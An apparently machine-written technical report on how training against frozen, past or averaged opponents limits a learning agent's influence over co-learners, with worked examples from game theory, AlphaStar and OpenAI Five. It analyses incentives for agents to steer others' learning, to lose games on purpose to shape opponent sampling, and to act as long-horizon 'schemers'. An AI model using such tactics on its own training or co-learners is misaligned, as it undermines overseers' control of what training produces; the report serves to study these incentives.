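# Training against frozen, past and averaged opponents as a limit on an agent's influence over co-learners

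## Co-learners, influence beyond the episode, and how training opponents are chosen

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more agents learn in the same environment, each adjusting its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. Training usually proceeds in episodes, which are complete runs of a task or game over which the designer adds up each agent's reward. Between episodes, a learning algorithm updates the policies using the record of play. Agents whose policies update during the same training run are co-learners. An agent's actions in one episode become part of the data used to update its co-learners, and so influence how they behave in the next. Several common practices, such as training against saved copies of earlier policies, weaken this influence. Developers mostly adopted these practices to make training stable, so how far they limit influence, and what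 drawbacks this has, is a separate question.

The prisoner's dilemma in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) provides a small example. In each round, two players who both cooperate get −1 each, and two who both defect get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Suppose agents A and B play five episodes of 20 rounds, and B starts out choosing at random. A does best within the first episode by defecting every round, for an expected total of −20. Tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) has an expected total of −30.5.

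But B updates after the episode, and the direction of the update depends on what A did. Against constant defection, B loses a point every round it cooperates, so the update pushes it toward defection. Against tit-for-tat, B gains one point by defecting but loses two in the next round, when A copies the move, so the update pushes it toward cooperation. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that a single update takes B all the way to full defection or full cooperation. A then scores −40 in each of the four later episodes if it played constant defection, and −20 if it played tit-for-tat. Its total over the whole run is −180 with constant defection and −110.5 with tit-for-tat. By choosing tit-for-tat, A gives up about ten points in the first episode and gains twenty in each later one. Real learners move in much smaller steps, so A would need more episodes to recover the points it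 gave up.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, built a set-up of this kind using a small language model for both players. One model updates after every 20-round episode to raise its return per episode. The other updates only after a trial of five episodes and is trained to maximise reward over the whole trial. In an earlier system from Lu and colleagues, a case study in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the agent opens with tit-for-tat, which draws a simpler learner into cooperating.

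The *cross-episode channel* is the path from an agent's behaviour in one episode, through a co-learner's update, to the agent's reward in a later episode. *Opponent shaping* is acting to change what a co-learner learns, for one's own later benefit. The word "opponent" is customary even where the two agents' interests partly coincide. The idea goes back to *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster and colleagues, 2017), in which an agent optimises the return it would get after the other agent's next learning step. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) contrasts ordinary reinforcement learning, which assumes a stationary environment, with shaping methods, which assume that the other players are learning. B is what Lu and colleagues call a "naive learner", an agent that treats the others as part of the environment and as static between episodes.

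An agent can also influence others within an episode, without anyone's policy being updated. For example, a poker player can bluff, and a player in a repeated game can punish a defection two moves later. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) distinguishes this feedback within an episode from the "cross-episode effects" of an agent's actions on the policy changes of others. Blocking the cross-episode effects would not change the agent's influence within an episode.

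### Why a designer might want the channel closed

A designer who calls something an episode often wants the agent to care about what happens inside it and about nothing later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, points out that the label does not guarantee this, and distinguishes two meanings of the word. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess, at the end of which the designer gives reward. The "incentivized episode" is the stretch of time over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. The two can differ. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can each day either take +1 for itself or give +10 to the next day's agent. If the designer calls a day an episode, training may or may not press the agent to give up today's point.

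An open cross-episode channel is one way this can happen. The agent's score in a single episode is then no longer a good guide to what training favours, because losing deliberately may improve its scores in later episodes. The co-learner may also be harmed. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that adversaries can exploit agents by steering their learning. Carlsmith is concerned about "schemers", models that pursue goals extending beyond the episode and behave well in training as a means to power. Training that rewards sacrifice across episodes seems to push models in that direction.

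Closing the channel would remove only that push. Carlsmith notes that a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could still end up wanting gold coins over all time, because pursuing the longer-term goal may earn just as much reward within the ten minutes. Closing the channel would also remove a way to help co-learners cooperate. Naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma typically settle on mutual defection, the worst joint outcome, and Lu and colleagues developed their shaping method partly to avoid it.

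### Removing an incentive and hiding it

A designer could leave B learning and train A on the reward of one episode at a time. Whether this is as good as closing the channel depends on a distinction drawn in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The paper studies algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs, such as a news recommender that alters its audience. An agent whose co-learner changes in response to it fits this description.

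In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour will increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would, given enough capacity and training experience, learn to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited capacity or bad luck, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which incentives a training method hides. Their example is a recommender that could improve its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. This incentive is present whenever some users are easier to predict than others. An algorithm hides it if the algorithm does not register how its recommendations affect who comes back.

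Applied to the prisoner's dilemma above, the terms sort the designer's options as follows:

- If A updates after each episode on that episode's reward alone, the incentive to invest in B is still present, because A's total over the five episodes would be higher. The training rule hides it, if it works as intended.
- If the designer then adds a loop that selects among many copies of A by their results in late episodes, the incentive may be revealed. The copies that invested early now have the better-behaved partners.
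- If B never updates, nothing A does in the first episode can change B in the second. The incentive to shape B is absent, whatever algorithm trains A.

The middle case is realistic, because population-based training, a widely used method, trains many learners in parallel and at intervals replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which the designer keeps whichever does best in the last game. If an agent could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one, selection would favour doing so, even if each update was based on only a single game.

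So a per-episode objective protects the designer only as long as the training algorithm keeps the incentive hidden, and Krueger and colleagues warn that seemingly innocuous changes to the algorithm can reveal it. In their experiments, even a method that optimizes only immediate reward sometimes reveals the incentive without any outer loop. Removing the incentive is more reliable, though an agent with no incentive to change its partner may still do so incidentally. Their definition also treats the presence of an incentive as a matter of degree, so a practice that only weakens the channel leaves a smaller incentive in place.

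### Live opponents, and why developers moved away from them

The channel is most direct in *live self-play*, in which an agent trains against its own policy as it updates or against a current co-learner. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, "vanilla" self-play, as training against the latest version of oneself. In the survey's formal scheme, policy *i* trains against policy *i* − 1, which is strictly speaking a very recent snapshot, so how current the opponent is depends on how often the developer refreshes the copy.

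Vanilla self-play works well in transitive games, where if one strategy beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. In other games it can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent whose copy plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, so each policy beats its predecessor but the agent makes no overall progress. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) adds that agents may forget how to handle earlier versions of themselves. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) points out that the opponent changes along with the policy, so the training objective keeps changing too.

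### Brown's rule and Robinson's theorem

In 1949, George W. Brown of the RAND Corporation proposed the remedy that many later methods imitate. His procedure, now called *fictitious play*, was designed to solve two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player responds to all of the other's past play.

Let $A$ be the payoff matrix, so that the column player pays the row player $A_{ij}$ when they choose row $i$ and column $j$. After $t$ rounds, let $\bar x_t$ and $\bar y_t$ be the frequencies with which the two have used each of their actions. The next choices are best responses to those frequencies:

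$$i_{t+1} \in \arg\max_i\,(A\bar y_t)_i, \qquad j_{t+1} \in \arg\min_j\,(\bar x_t^{\top}A)_j .$$

The players then add the new choices to the averages. For the row player,

$$\bar x_{t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\,\bar x_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,e_{i_{t+1}},$$

where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in place $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The newest move thus enters with weight $1/(t+1)$, and a single round matters less and less as the history grows.

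Brown conjectured that the averages solve the game, and Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved it. For any finite two-player zero-sum game with value $v$, the payoff that the row player can expect when both sides play optimally (the column player expects $-v$),

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\min_j\,(\bar x_t^{\top}A)_j \;=\; \lim_{t\to\infty}\max_i\,(A\bar y_t)_i \;=\; v .$$

A strategy's *exploitability* is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it beyond the value of the game, $v$. For a row player's strategy $x$, it is $v - \min_j (x^{\top}A)_j$. In rock-paper-scissors with stakes of one point, "always rock" has exploitability 1, because paper beats it every time, and an even mix has exploitability 0. By Robinson's theorem, the exploitability of both players' average strategies goes to zero.

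The averages converge slowly. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, note that Robinson's proof implies a worst-case bound of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ after $t$ rounds of a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. With three actions each, halving the bound takes sixteen times as many rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, they show the average spiraling slowly in toward the equilibrium. The guarantee covers only the averages, so the action a player is using at any moment may remain highly exploitable.

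The result can fail outside zero-sum games. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, recalls that Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which the averages never converge. Berger also notes that Brown had the players update in turn, while most later writers have them update simultaneously. Robinson's proof holds for both versions. The restriction to zero-sum games matters more here, because opponent shaping has attracted most interest in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can gain or lose together.

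### Frozen opponents, checkpoint pools and populations

*Fictitious self-play* applies Brown's idea to reinforcement learning. Averaging neural networks directly is awkward, so recent versions approximate the average by sampling policy *i*'s opponents from its *i* − 1 predecessors with equal probability. This requires a *checkpoint pool*, a store of past policies. Every opponent from the pool is a *frozen opponent*, meaning its parameters do not change while the agent trains against it.

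Pools differ in how they weight past opponents. Zhang and colleagues describe a scheme that samples evenly from the more recent part of the history, with a single setting, δ, for how much of the older part to leave out. The scheme is fictitious self-play at δ = 0 and vanilla self-play at δ = 1. *Prioritised sampling* uses results instead of age, because an even sample wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats easily. A common rule weights each snapshot by (1 − *w*)<sup>*p*</sup>, where *w* is the agent's win rate against it. With *p* = ½, the value in *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a fighting game, a snapshot the agent beats half the time comes up a little over twice as often as one it beats nine times in ten.

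The simplest alternative is to train against a single frozen opponent. In one experiment in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), the agent plays the card game only against one deterministic strategy that never changes. More often, the opponent is frozen temporarily and later resumes learning. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-play in which the two sides take turns learning, each frozen while the other adapts.

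Developers can also enlarge the set of learners. For The Win, an agent for the video game Quake III, came from a population of policies that trained in parallel, each drawing its teammates and opponents from the others. In the one-against-one version that Zhang and colleagues formalise, each policy in a population of *N* is chosen as the opponent with probability 1/*N*. These opponents are all still learning, so a large population does not remove an agent's influence over their learning the way freezing them would. If it limits influence, it does so by making any one co-player a small part of an agent's future. A *league* combines both approaches by training current agents and saved checkpoints against one another under set matching rules.

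Developers say they make these choices for stability and skill. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulation, favours recent checkpoints "to reduce forgetting while keeping pressure from recent policies". *SkyNet* (2026), which trains agents for the card game Skyjo, mixes in past versions to prevent collapse and oscillation. Any effect on an agent's influence over its co-learners is a by-product, and the settings reflect that. SkyNet draws the current policy as the self-play opponent 70% of the time and FootsiesGym 80%, so most self-play games are still against a live copy.

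## What each practice removes, traced through the training loop

An agent benefits from influencing a co-learner only if the co-learner updates on the agent's behaviour and the agent later plays against the updated co-learner. Opponent-shaping research gives an exact expression for the effect of one update. Whether the agent ever faces the updated co-learner depends on when the system saves copies of policies and how it draws opponents from them.

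### The shaping term

Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of the agent's policy and the opponent's, and let $V^1$ and $V^2$ be the total reward each can expect. A naive learner changes $\theta^1$ in the direction $\nabla_1 V^1$, which raises its own reward if the opponent stays as it is. The agent in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA) instead maximises the reward it would get after the opponent's next learning step:

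$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_2V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

Here $\eta$ is the opponent's learning rate. The step depends on $\theta^1$ because the opponent learns from games against the agent. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_2V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

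Substituting the opponent's step and differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$ yields three terms:

$$\nabla_1V^1\;+\;\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2)\,\nabla_2V^1\;+\;\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^1)\,\nabla_2V^2 .$$

The matrix $\nabla_1\nabla_2V$ holds the mixed second derivatives, with a row for each of the agent's parameters and a column for each of the opponent's.

The middle term is the shaping term. Its last factor, $\nabla_2V^1$, is the direction in which a change in the opponent would help the agent most. The matrix in front of it describes how the agent's parameters alter the opponent's next step. Their product is the direction in which the agent should move to make the opponent learn something useful to it. The third term adapts the agent to the opponent's expected learning step without trying to change that step. The original LOLA rule drops this term, while *Stable Opponent Shaping in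 Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) keeps it. The paper also examines LookAhead, a method that has the third term but no shaping term. LookAhead mostly defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where LOLA finds tit-for-tat.

Both extra terms are proportional to $\eta$. If the designer freezes the opponent, $\eta$ is zero and only the naive learner's gradient is left.

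In a game from Letcher and colleagues, two riders face opposite ways on a tandem and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. The first minimises a loss of $(x+y)^2-2x$ and the second a loss of $(x+y)^2-2y$, so each wants to pedal forwards, but both suffer if the forces do not roughly cancel. Whenever $x+y=1$, neither rider can lower its loss by changing only its own force. But if the first rider pushes one unit harder, the second rider's next update reduces $y$by an extra $2\eta$, and near this point each unit of reduction lowers the first rider's loss by about 2. The shaping term therefore pushes the first rider forwards with strength $4\eta$, or zero if the second rider is frozen.

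When both riders are LOLA agents, each pushes harder because it expects the other to yield. Letcher and colleagues show that the pair can then converge only to outcomes that are worse for both, whatever the learning rate. So removing an agent's influence over its co-learner does not always reduce cooperation, though it would in the prisoner's dilemma.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* makes the point about frozen opponents without assuming anything about how the agent learns. If the opponent chooses action $b$ in state $s$ with a fixed probability density $\pi(b\mid s)$, one can average over its actions and treat it as part of the environment:

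$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)=\int \pi(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,db .$$

The left side is the chance of reaching state $s'$ after the agent's action $a$. Nothing on the right depends on what the agent did in earlier episodes, so the game has become an ordinary single-agent problem. (An opponent with memory can still react within an episode, since frozen weights do not stop that.)

One limit of the LOLA derivation is that the agent uses an assumed value of $\eta$, which, as *COLA* (2022) points out, may differ from the opponent's actual learning rate. A LOLA agent that wasn't told its opponent was frozen would keep giving up reward to shape it, and would gain nothing in return. Freezing removes the benefit of shaping, but an agent won't stop trying to shape its opponent until it detects that the benefit is gone.

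LOLA's other limit is that it looks only one step ahead, which Garcia Segura and colleagues list among its main weaknesses. The model-free methods that *Leading the Pack* (2023) describes avoid this by maximising reward over a trial of many episodes. The difference matters when opponents come from a checkpoint pool. The one-step shaping term is then zero, because the opponent will not update. But the co-learner that supplies the pool may still be learning from the agent, and its new checkpoints may return as opponents many episodes later.

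### One investment under four practices

Suppose the agent can alter the co-learner's next checkpoint by giving up 1 point in the current episode, and that it scores 3 points more in an episode against the altered checkpoint than against an ordinary one. The system saves one checkpoint per episode, and later checkpoints are unaffected.

In live training, the agent meets the altered policy in the next episode and nets +2. If its opponent is a permanent snapshot, it never meets the altered policy and nets −1. If the system draws opponents uniformly from the last 10 checkpoints, the altered one stays in the pool for ten episodes and has a one-in-ten chance of being drawn in each. The agent gains an expected 0.3 points per episode, or 3 in total, and again nets +2.

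The agent takes longer to benefit if the pool keeps growing. If the altered checkpoint brings the pool to 100, the chance of meeting it is 1/100 in the next episode, 1/101 in the one after, and so on. The agent's expected gain after $n$ episodes is roughly $3\ln(1+n/100)$, which makes up for what it gave up after about 40 episodes and matches live training after about 170. Because the altered checkpoint never leaves the pool, the expected gain has no upper limit, and in a long enough run it would exceed the gain from live training.

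A delayed return is worth less to an agent that discounts later episodes more heavily, or whose training objective covers only a few of them. The table shows the net result for an agent that discounts each later episode by a factor of 0.9, and for one that maximises reward over a five-episode trial and gives up reward in the first episode for a later return.

| Opponent | No discount | Discount of 0.9 per episode | Five-episode trial | Credit within the episode only |
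|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live co-learner | +2 | +1.70 | +2 | −1 |
| Permanent snapshot | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Uniform draw from last 10 | +2 | +0.76 | +0.20 | −1 |
| Ever-growing pool, now 100 | repays after about 40 episodes | −0.75 | −0.88 | −1 |

Pools therefore delay and spread the agent's influence more than they destroy it. How much protection this gives depends on the agent's horizon. For a window of $K$ checkpoints and a discount factor $\gamma$, the net is

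$$-1+\frac{3}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma^{k}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the investment produces a net gain for windows of up to 25 checkpoints and a net loss for larger ones. With no discount, it produces a net gain for every window size if training lasts long enough.

Some windows widen as training proceeds. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) trains simulated wrestlers with the $\delta$ scheme, in which the window runs from version $\delta v$ to the latest version, $v$. With $\delta=0.5$, a checkpoint saved at episode 100 stays available until episode 200, and the agent can expect to meet it about 1.4 times. In the example, the undiscounted net would be about +3.2, higher than in live training, and the net at a discount of 0.9 would be about −0.5.

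Mixing in live games changes the result much more than the design of the pool does. If four games in five are against the current co-learner, the agent's expected gain in the next episode is 2.4 of its 3 points. This leaves a discounted net of +1.16 before counting anything from the pool.

The example is too simple in at least one way. A real co-learner's later checkpoints develop from the altered one, so a change may persist through several of them. This would raise the return in both the live and pooled cases, but the return for a permanent snapshot would still be zero.

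The last column of the table is the usual case in reinforcement learning, where the incentive is hidden against live and pooled opponents and absent against a permanent snapshot. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* shows how a designer might restore an effective incentive by adding a reward, given within the episode, for returning benefits and harms to the agent that caused them. An agent with such a bonus could find the 1-point investment worthwhile without credit for later episodes. Since the bonus does not depend on whether the other agent learns, freezing the opponent would not remove it.

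### The agent's own snapshots

In most self-play systems the pool contains the agent's own past policies, so the agent can affect its future opponents without influencing anyone else's learning. When the system saves a copy of its current policy, the agent may face that copy later. An agent that cared about later episodes could benefit from being cooperative at that moment, or from having a weakness that it would know how to exploit.

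How soon an agent can benefit from shaping its future opponents depends on the checkpoint schedule. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* saves a checkpoint every 2,000 updates and redraws opponents every 200. It draws the newest checkpoint with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and divides the remaining probability evenly among older ones. Every opponent is frozen, but a newly saved policy supplies most of the opposition for the next 2,000 updates. Behaviour that the agent adopts and abandons between two saves never enters the pool.

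*FootsiesGym* saves a snapshot every 614,400 steps of play, or about 40 times in a full run, and keeps up to 16. Once the store is full, it replaces snapshots at random using reservoir sampling, which gives every snapshot so far an equal chance of being in the store. By the end of the run that chance is about 40%. A particular snapshot may drop out early or never enter, which makes it riskier for an agent to rely on influencing that one. On average, though, each snapshot is diluted as it would be in a pool that kept every snapshot.

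### Alternating rounds

When two sides take turns learning, as in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the opponent's learning rate and the shaping term are both zero during the agent's round. But when the roles swap, the opponent trains against the agent's frozen policy for a whole round. Its next policy then depends on the agent's last one through many learning steps, whereas in live training it would take only one step before the agent's next update.

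The tandem shows how strong this can be. If the riders start at $x+y=1$ and the first pushes one unit harder than is best for it in the current round, its loss rises by 1. In the next round, the second rider responds best by reducing $y$ by one unit, which restores $x+y=1$. The first rider's loss is now 2 lower than at the start, and stays there as long as that rider holds its position. A rider that optimised each round separately would never make the first push, but one that looked across rounds would want to push without limit, because the other would always give way.

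This path depends only on the agent's policy at the end of a round. The agent could play selfishly for most of the round, then switch just before the swap to the policy it wants the opponent to respond to. Influencing the opponent could then mean giving up very little reward, at least for an agent that tracked the schedule.

Qin, Pang and Yu (2019), in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models*, combine alternating rounds with averaging. In the simpler version they describe, the opponent trains to beat the agent's current policy and then joins a pool from which the agent's later opponents are drawn uniformly. The opponent still responds strongly to the agent's current policy, but the agent faces that opponent less often. In their full method, the opponent in round $t$ faces the agent's newest policy with probability $1/t$ and a mixture of its earlier policies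 the rest of the time. By round 10, the agent's latest policy accounts for a tenth of the opponent's training games, and that opponent is one of ten in the pool, so the agent's influence over any one round is diluted twice. A best response to a mixture can still change abruptly when the mixture changes slightly, so a tenth of the games does not necessarily mean a tenth of the effect.

### When results decide whom the agent meets

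Prioritised sampling lets the agent influence its future without changing a co-learner's update, so this influence falls outside the cross-episode channel. It still creates the same kind of incentive, because losing now may bring better games later.

The best-known rule, prioritised fictitious self-play, comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, draw a frozen opponent $B$ for a learning agent $A$ from a set $\mathcal C$ with probability

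$$P(B)=\frac{f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal C}f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }C])}.$$

The default weighting, $f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^p$, is the common rule described earlier, with $p>0$. The alternative, $f_{\text{var}}(x)=x(1-x)$, favours opponents near the agent's own level. Both give zero weight to an opponent that the agent always beats. This limits what an agent can gain by leaving weak snapshots in the pool, since they are no longer drawn once it always beats them.

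But it also means that an agent can raise its average win rate by losing some games on purpose. Suppose the pool holds only two opponents and $p=1$. The agent can beat X every time and Y half the time. If it always tries to win, X has weight 0, so the agent plays only Y and wins 50% of its games. If it deliberately loses a fifth of its games against X, the weights become 0.2 and 0.5. It then meets X in two games out of seven, and its overall win rate rises to about 59%. Freezing the opponents doesn't prevent this, since neither opponent changes in the example. An agent credited one game at a time gains nothing by losing on purpose, but a process that selected agents by their average win rate in training might favour those that do.

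*FootsiesGym* estimates the win rates in dedicated evaluation games and smooths the estimates over time. Losing a training game therefore has no direct effect on the weights, and the agent would need to play the same way in the evaluation games to benefit.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, used a different rule. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it played 80% of its training games against its latest parameters and 20% against past versions. Each past version $i$ has a quality score $q_i$, and the system draws it with probability

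$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

Every 10 iterations the current agent joins the pool, with a score equal to the highest one there. If the current agent beats version $i$, the score changes by

$$q_i\leftarrow q_i-\frac{\eta}{Np_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions and $\eta$ is 0.01 (here a step size for the scores, not an opponent's learning rate). If the agent loses, the score stays the same.

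Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for how often each version comes up. If the agent beats version $i$ in a fraction $w_i$ of their games, the score falls by an average of $\eta w_i/N$ per game against the pool, whatever $p_i$ is. With 100 past versions, a version that the agent beats 90% of the time would take about 17,000 such games to become half as likely, relative to one that it beats half the time. A single deliberate loss therefore has very little effect. It leaves the opponent's score unchanged, so that opponent becomes relatively more likely only as other scores fall. New snapshots start with the top score, so an agent that had shaped its latest snapshot would tend to meet it soon.

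In the other 80% of games, a live opponent can update many times before the game ends, so the boundary between episodes is less protective than it looks. Early in the project, each worker machine played a whole game with one set of parameters. Berner and colleagues found that this left the training data out of date, so they had the machines send data in pieces of about 30 seconds of play while continuing the same game. The loop from new parameters to new data takes one to two minutes, while a game lasts about 45 minutes and the machines run it at half speed. Some of the agent's influence on its learning could therefore come back before the episode ends, where limiting credit to the episode would not hide it. The amount is probably tiny for any single game, because a game has about 20,000 steps and an update at peak used nearly three million. But the same policy plays all the games at once,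 so a habit shared by every copy would affect the update much more than one game would.

Other methods choose opponents by solving a game among the saved policies. Zhang and colleagues illustrate one such method, double oracle, with rock-paper-scissors. The pool starts with only rock, so the first learner trains against rock and learns to play paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper, so the next learner trains only against paper and learns to play scissors. Once scissors joins the pool, the equilibrium gives each policy a weight of one third, so rock regains the weight it had lost. An agent's influence through a saved policy can therefore disappear for a time and return, depending on which other policies are in the pool.

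### Exploiters in a league

AlphaStar's league had twelve learners: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. A main agent played 35% of its games in self-play against current main agents and 50% against opponents drawn by priority from all past players. The remaining 15% were against past main agents it could no longer beat and past main exploiters, or went to self-play if none qualified. At least 35% of its games were therefore against opponents that were still learning. It also added a frozen copy of itself to the league every two billion steps, or about every eleven hours at the reported speed of 50,000 steps per second.

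Exploiters add a slower path of influence. In *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), a main exploiter is described as learning only to defeat the current main agent, then entering the pool that the main agent trains against. In AlphaStar's version, an exploiter that is winning fewer than a fifth of its games plays half of its games against older copies of the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues add the exploiter to the league once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after four billion steps. It then restarts from a policy that imitates human players. According to *TStarBot-X* (2020), which rebuilt this kind of league, the full period before a restart lasts about 24 hours.

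A main agent's behaviour strongly affects what the exploiter becomes, because the exploiter's whole objective is to exploit that behaviour. In principle, a main agent could leave an obvious weakness open, let the exploiter specialise in it, and close it before the frozen exploiter appeared in its own games. Losing would speed this up, since an exploiter that passes a 70% win rate joins the league early. The matching rules don't prevent this, but the reward discourages it, because AlphaStar's agents learn from the outcome of each match and the benefit would come hours later in other matches.

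A main agent's influence on league exploiters is more diffuse, because they train against past players from the whole league and meet the main agent only through copies already added to it. An exploiter joins the league once it beats every player in more than 70% of games, or after two billion steps, and then has a 25% chance of restarting. TStarBot-X reports an average of about two days between restarts. For a main agent to influence an exploiter and then face the result, the system has to save a copy of the main agent, train the exploiter against it, save the exploiter and then draw it as an opponent.

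The delays below run from the agent's behaviour to the first game in which it could matter.

| Practice | Path that remains | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Live self-play or a current co-learner | The opponent updates on the agent's behaviour | One update; possibly within the same game in OpenAI Five |
| One permanent snapshot | None through learning | Never |
| Alternating rounds | The opponent trains against the agent's frozen policy | Until the agent's next round |
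| Uniform draw from the last *K* checkpoints | Altered checkpoints, or the agent's own, return as opponents | From the next save; spread over *K* saves |
| Ever-growing uniform pool | The same, with a chance that shrinks as the pool grows | From the next save; no upper limit |
| OpenAI Five's mixture | Live games (80%); new snapshots enter with the top score, and scores fall only when the agent wins | One update for live games; up to 10 iterations for a new snapshot |
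| Prioritised fictitious self-play | The agent's results change whom it meets, even if every opponent is frozen | Until the system refreshes its win-rate estimates |
| League with main exploiters | An exploiter learns from the current main agent, then joins its pool | Up to about a day in AlphaStar, plus the wait for a draw |
| League with league exploiters | An exploiter learns from saved copies of the main agent, then joins its pool | Two saves and two draws |

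## Theorems on steering a learner that responds to averages

A co-learner that trains against an average of past play gives little weight to any one episode. This limits how much opponent shaping an agent can do with one episode, but the agent may still do a lot with five hundred. Game theorists study this as a contest between a *learner*, which follows a set rule for responding to the past, and an *optimizer*, which plans ahead, usually with knowledge of the rule. The two play the same small game repeatedly. To apply the results to training, we can treat each round as an episode and each action as the policy a player uses throughout that episode.

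### Steering a fictitious player

In *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework*, Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2021) let one player, the optimizer, abandon fictitious play while the other, the learner, keeps best-responding to the average of the optimizer's past play. In their example, the optimizer chooses U or D and the learner chooses L, B or R. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first.

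| | L | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| **D** | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

If both players follow fictitious play, they settle on U and L. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own action, and it gives the optimizer 6 per round. If the optimizer always plays D, the learner moves to R and the optimizer gets 7. The optimizer would get 15 from D if the learner played B, but B is not the learner's best response to constant D.

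It is the best response to some mixtures. If the optimizer has played U in a share $p$ of past rounds, the learner expects $1+9p$ from L, $8-p$ from B and $9-7p$ from R. B is therefore best whenever $p$ lies between 1/6 and 7/10. In that range the optimizer earns $10p+15(1-p)=15-5p$ per round, which is highest at $p=1/6$:

$$\tfrac16\cdot 10+\tfrac56\cdot 15=\tfrac{85}{6}\approx 14.17 .$$

The optimizer can get this by playing U once, then D five times, and repeating. The share of U never falls below one in six, so after the first round (when the learner has seen only U and plays L) the learner keeps playing B. At exactly one in six, the learner is indifferent between B and R, and Vundurthy and colleagues assume the learner picks whichever the optimizer prefers. Without that assumption, the optimizer could play U every fifth round and still earn 14.

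Each U gives up 5 points in its own round but keeps the learner at B in later rounds, so the influence works through the cross-episode channel. The learner gets about 7.83 points per round instead of the 10 it had at the Nash equilibrium.

The learner's long memory doesn't prevent this, and it also delays the learner's correction. If the optimizer had played U in 240 of the first 600 rounds, it could then play D 840 times in a row before the learner had any reason to stop playing B.

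### The Stackelberg value and no-regret learning

Vundurthy and colleagues call 7 the optimizer's Stackelberg payoff, but that figure allows it to commit only to a single action. The usual definition, which Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, adopt, lets it commit to a mixture. The *Stackelberg value* is the most a player can get by committing to a strategy to which the other then best-responds:

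$$V=\max_{\alpha}\;\max_{b\,\in\,\mathrm{BR}(\alpha)}u_O(\alpha,b).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the optimizer's mixture, $\mathrm{BR}(\alpha)$ is the set of the learner's best responses to it, and $u_O$ is the optimizer's payoff. In the game above, the optimizer can earn at most 6 when the learner plays L and about 7.17 when it plays R, so $V$ is 14.17. The optimizer earns exactly as much against a fictitious player as it would by publicly committing to a mixture.

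The Stackelberg value can be far above what two naive learners reach. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, suppose B must either cooperate or defect for a whole episode. Against tit-for-tat, B scores −20 by cooperating and −38 by defecting, so it cooperates. A therefore scores −20 per episode by committing to tit-for-tat, compared with −40 when both defect.

Other learners can be led in the same way. A learner's *regret* after $T$ rounds is the difference between what its best single action would have earned and what it did earn:

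$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a_t,b)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a_t,b_t).$$

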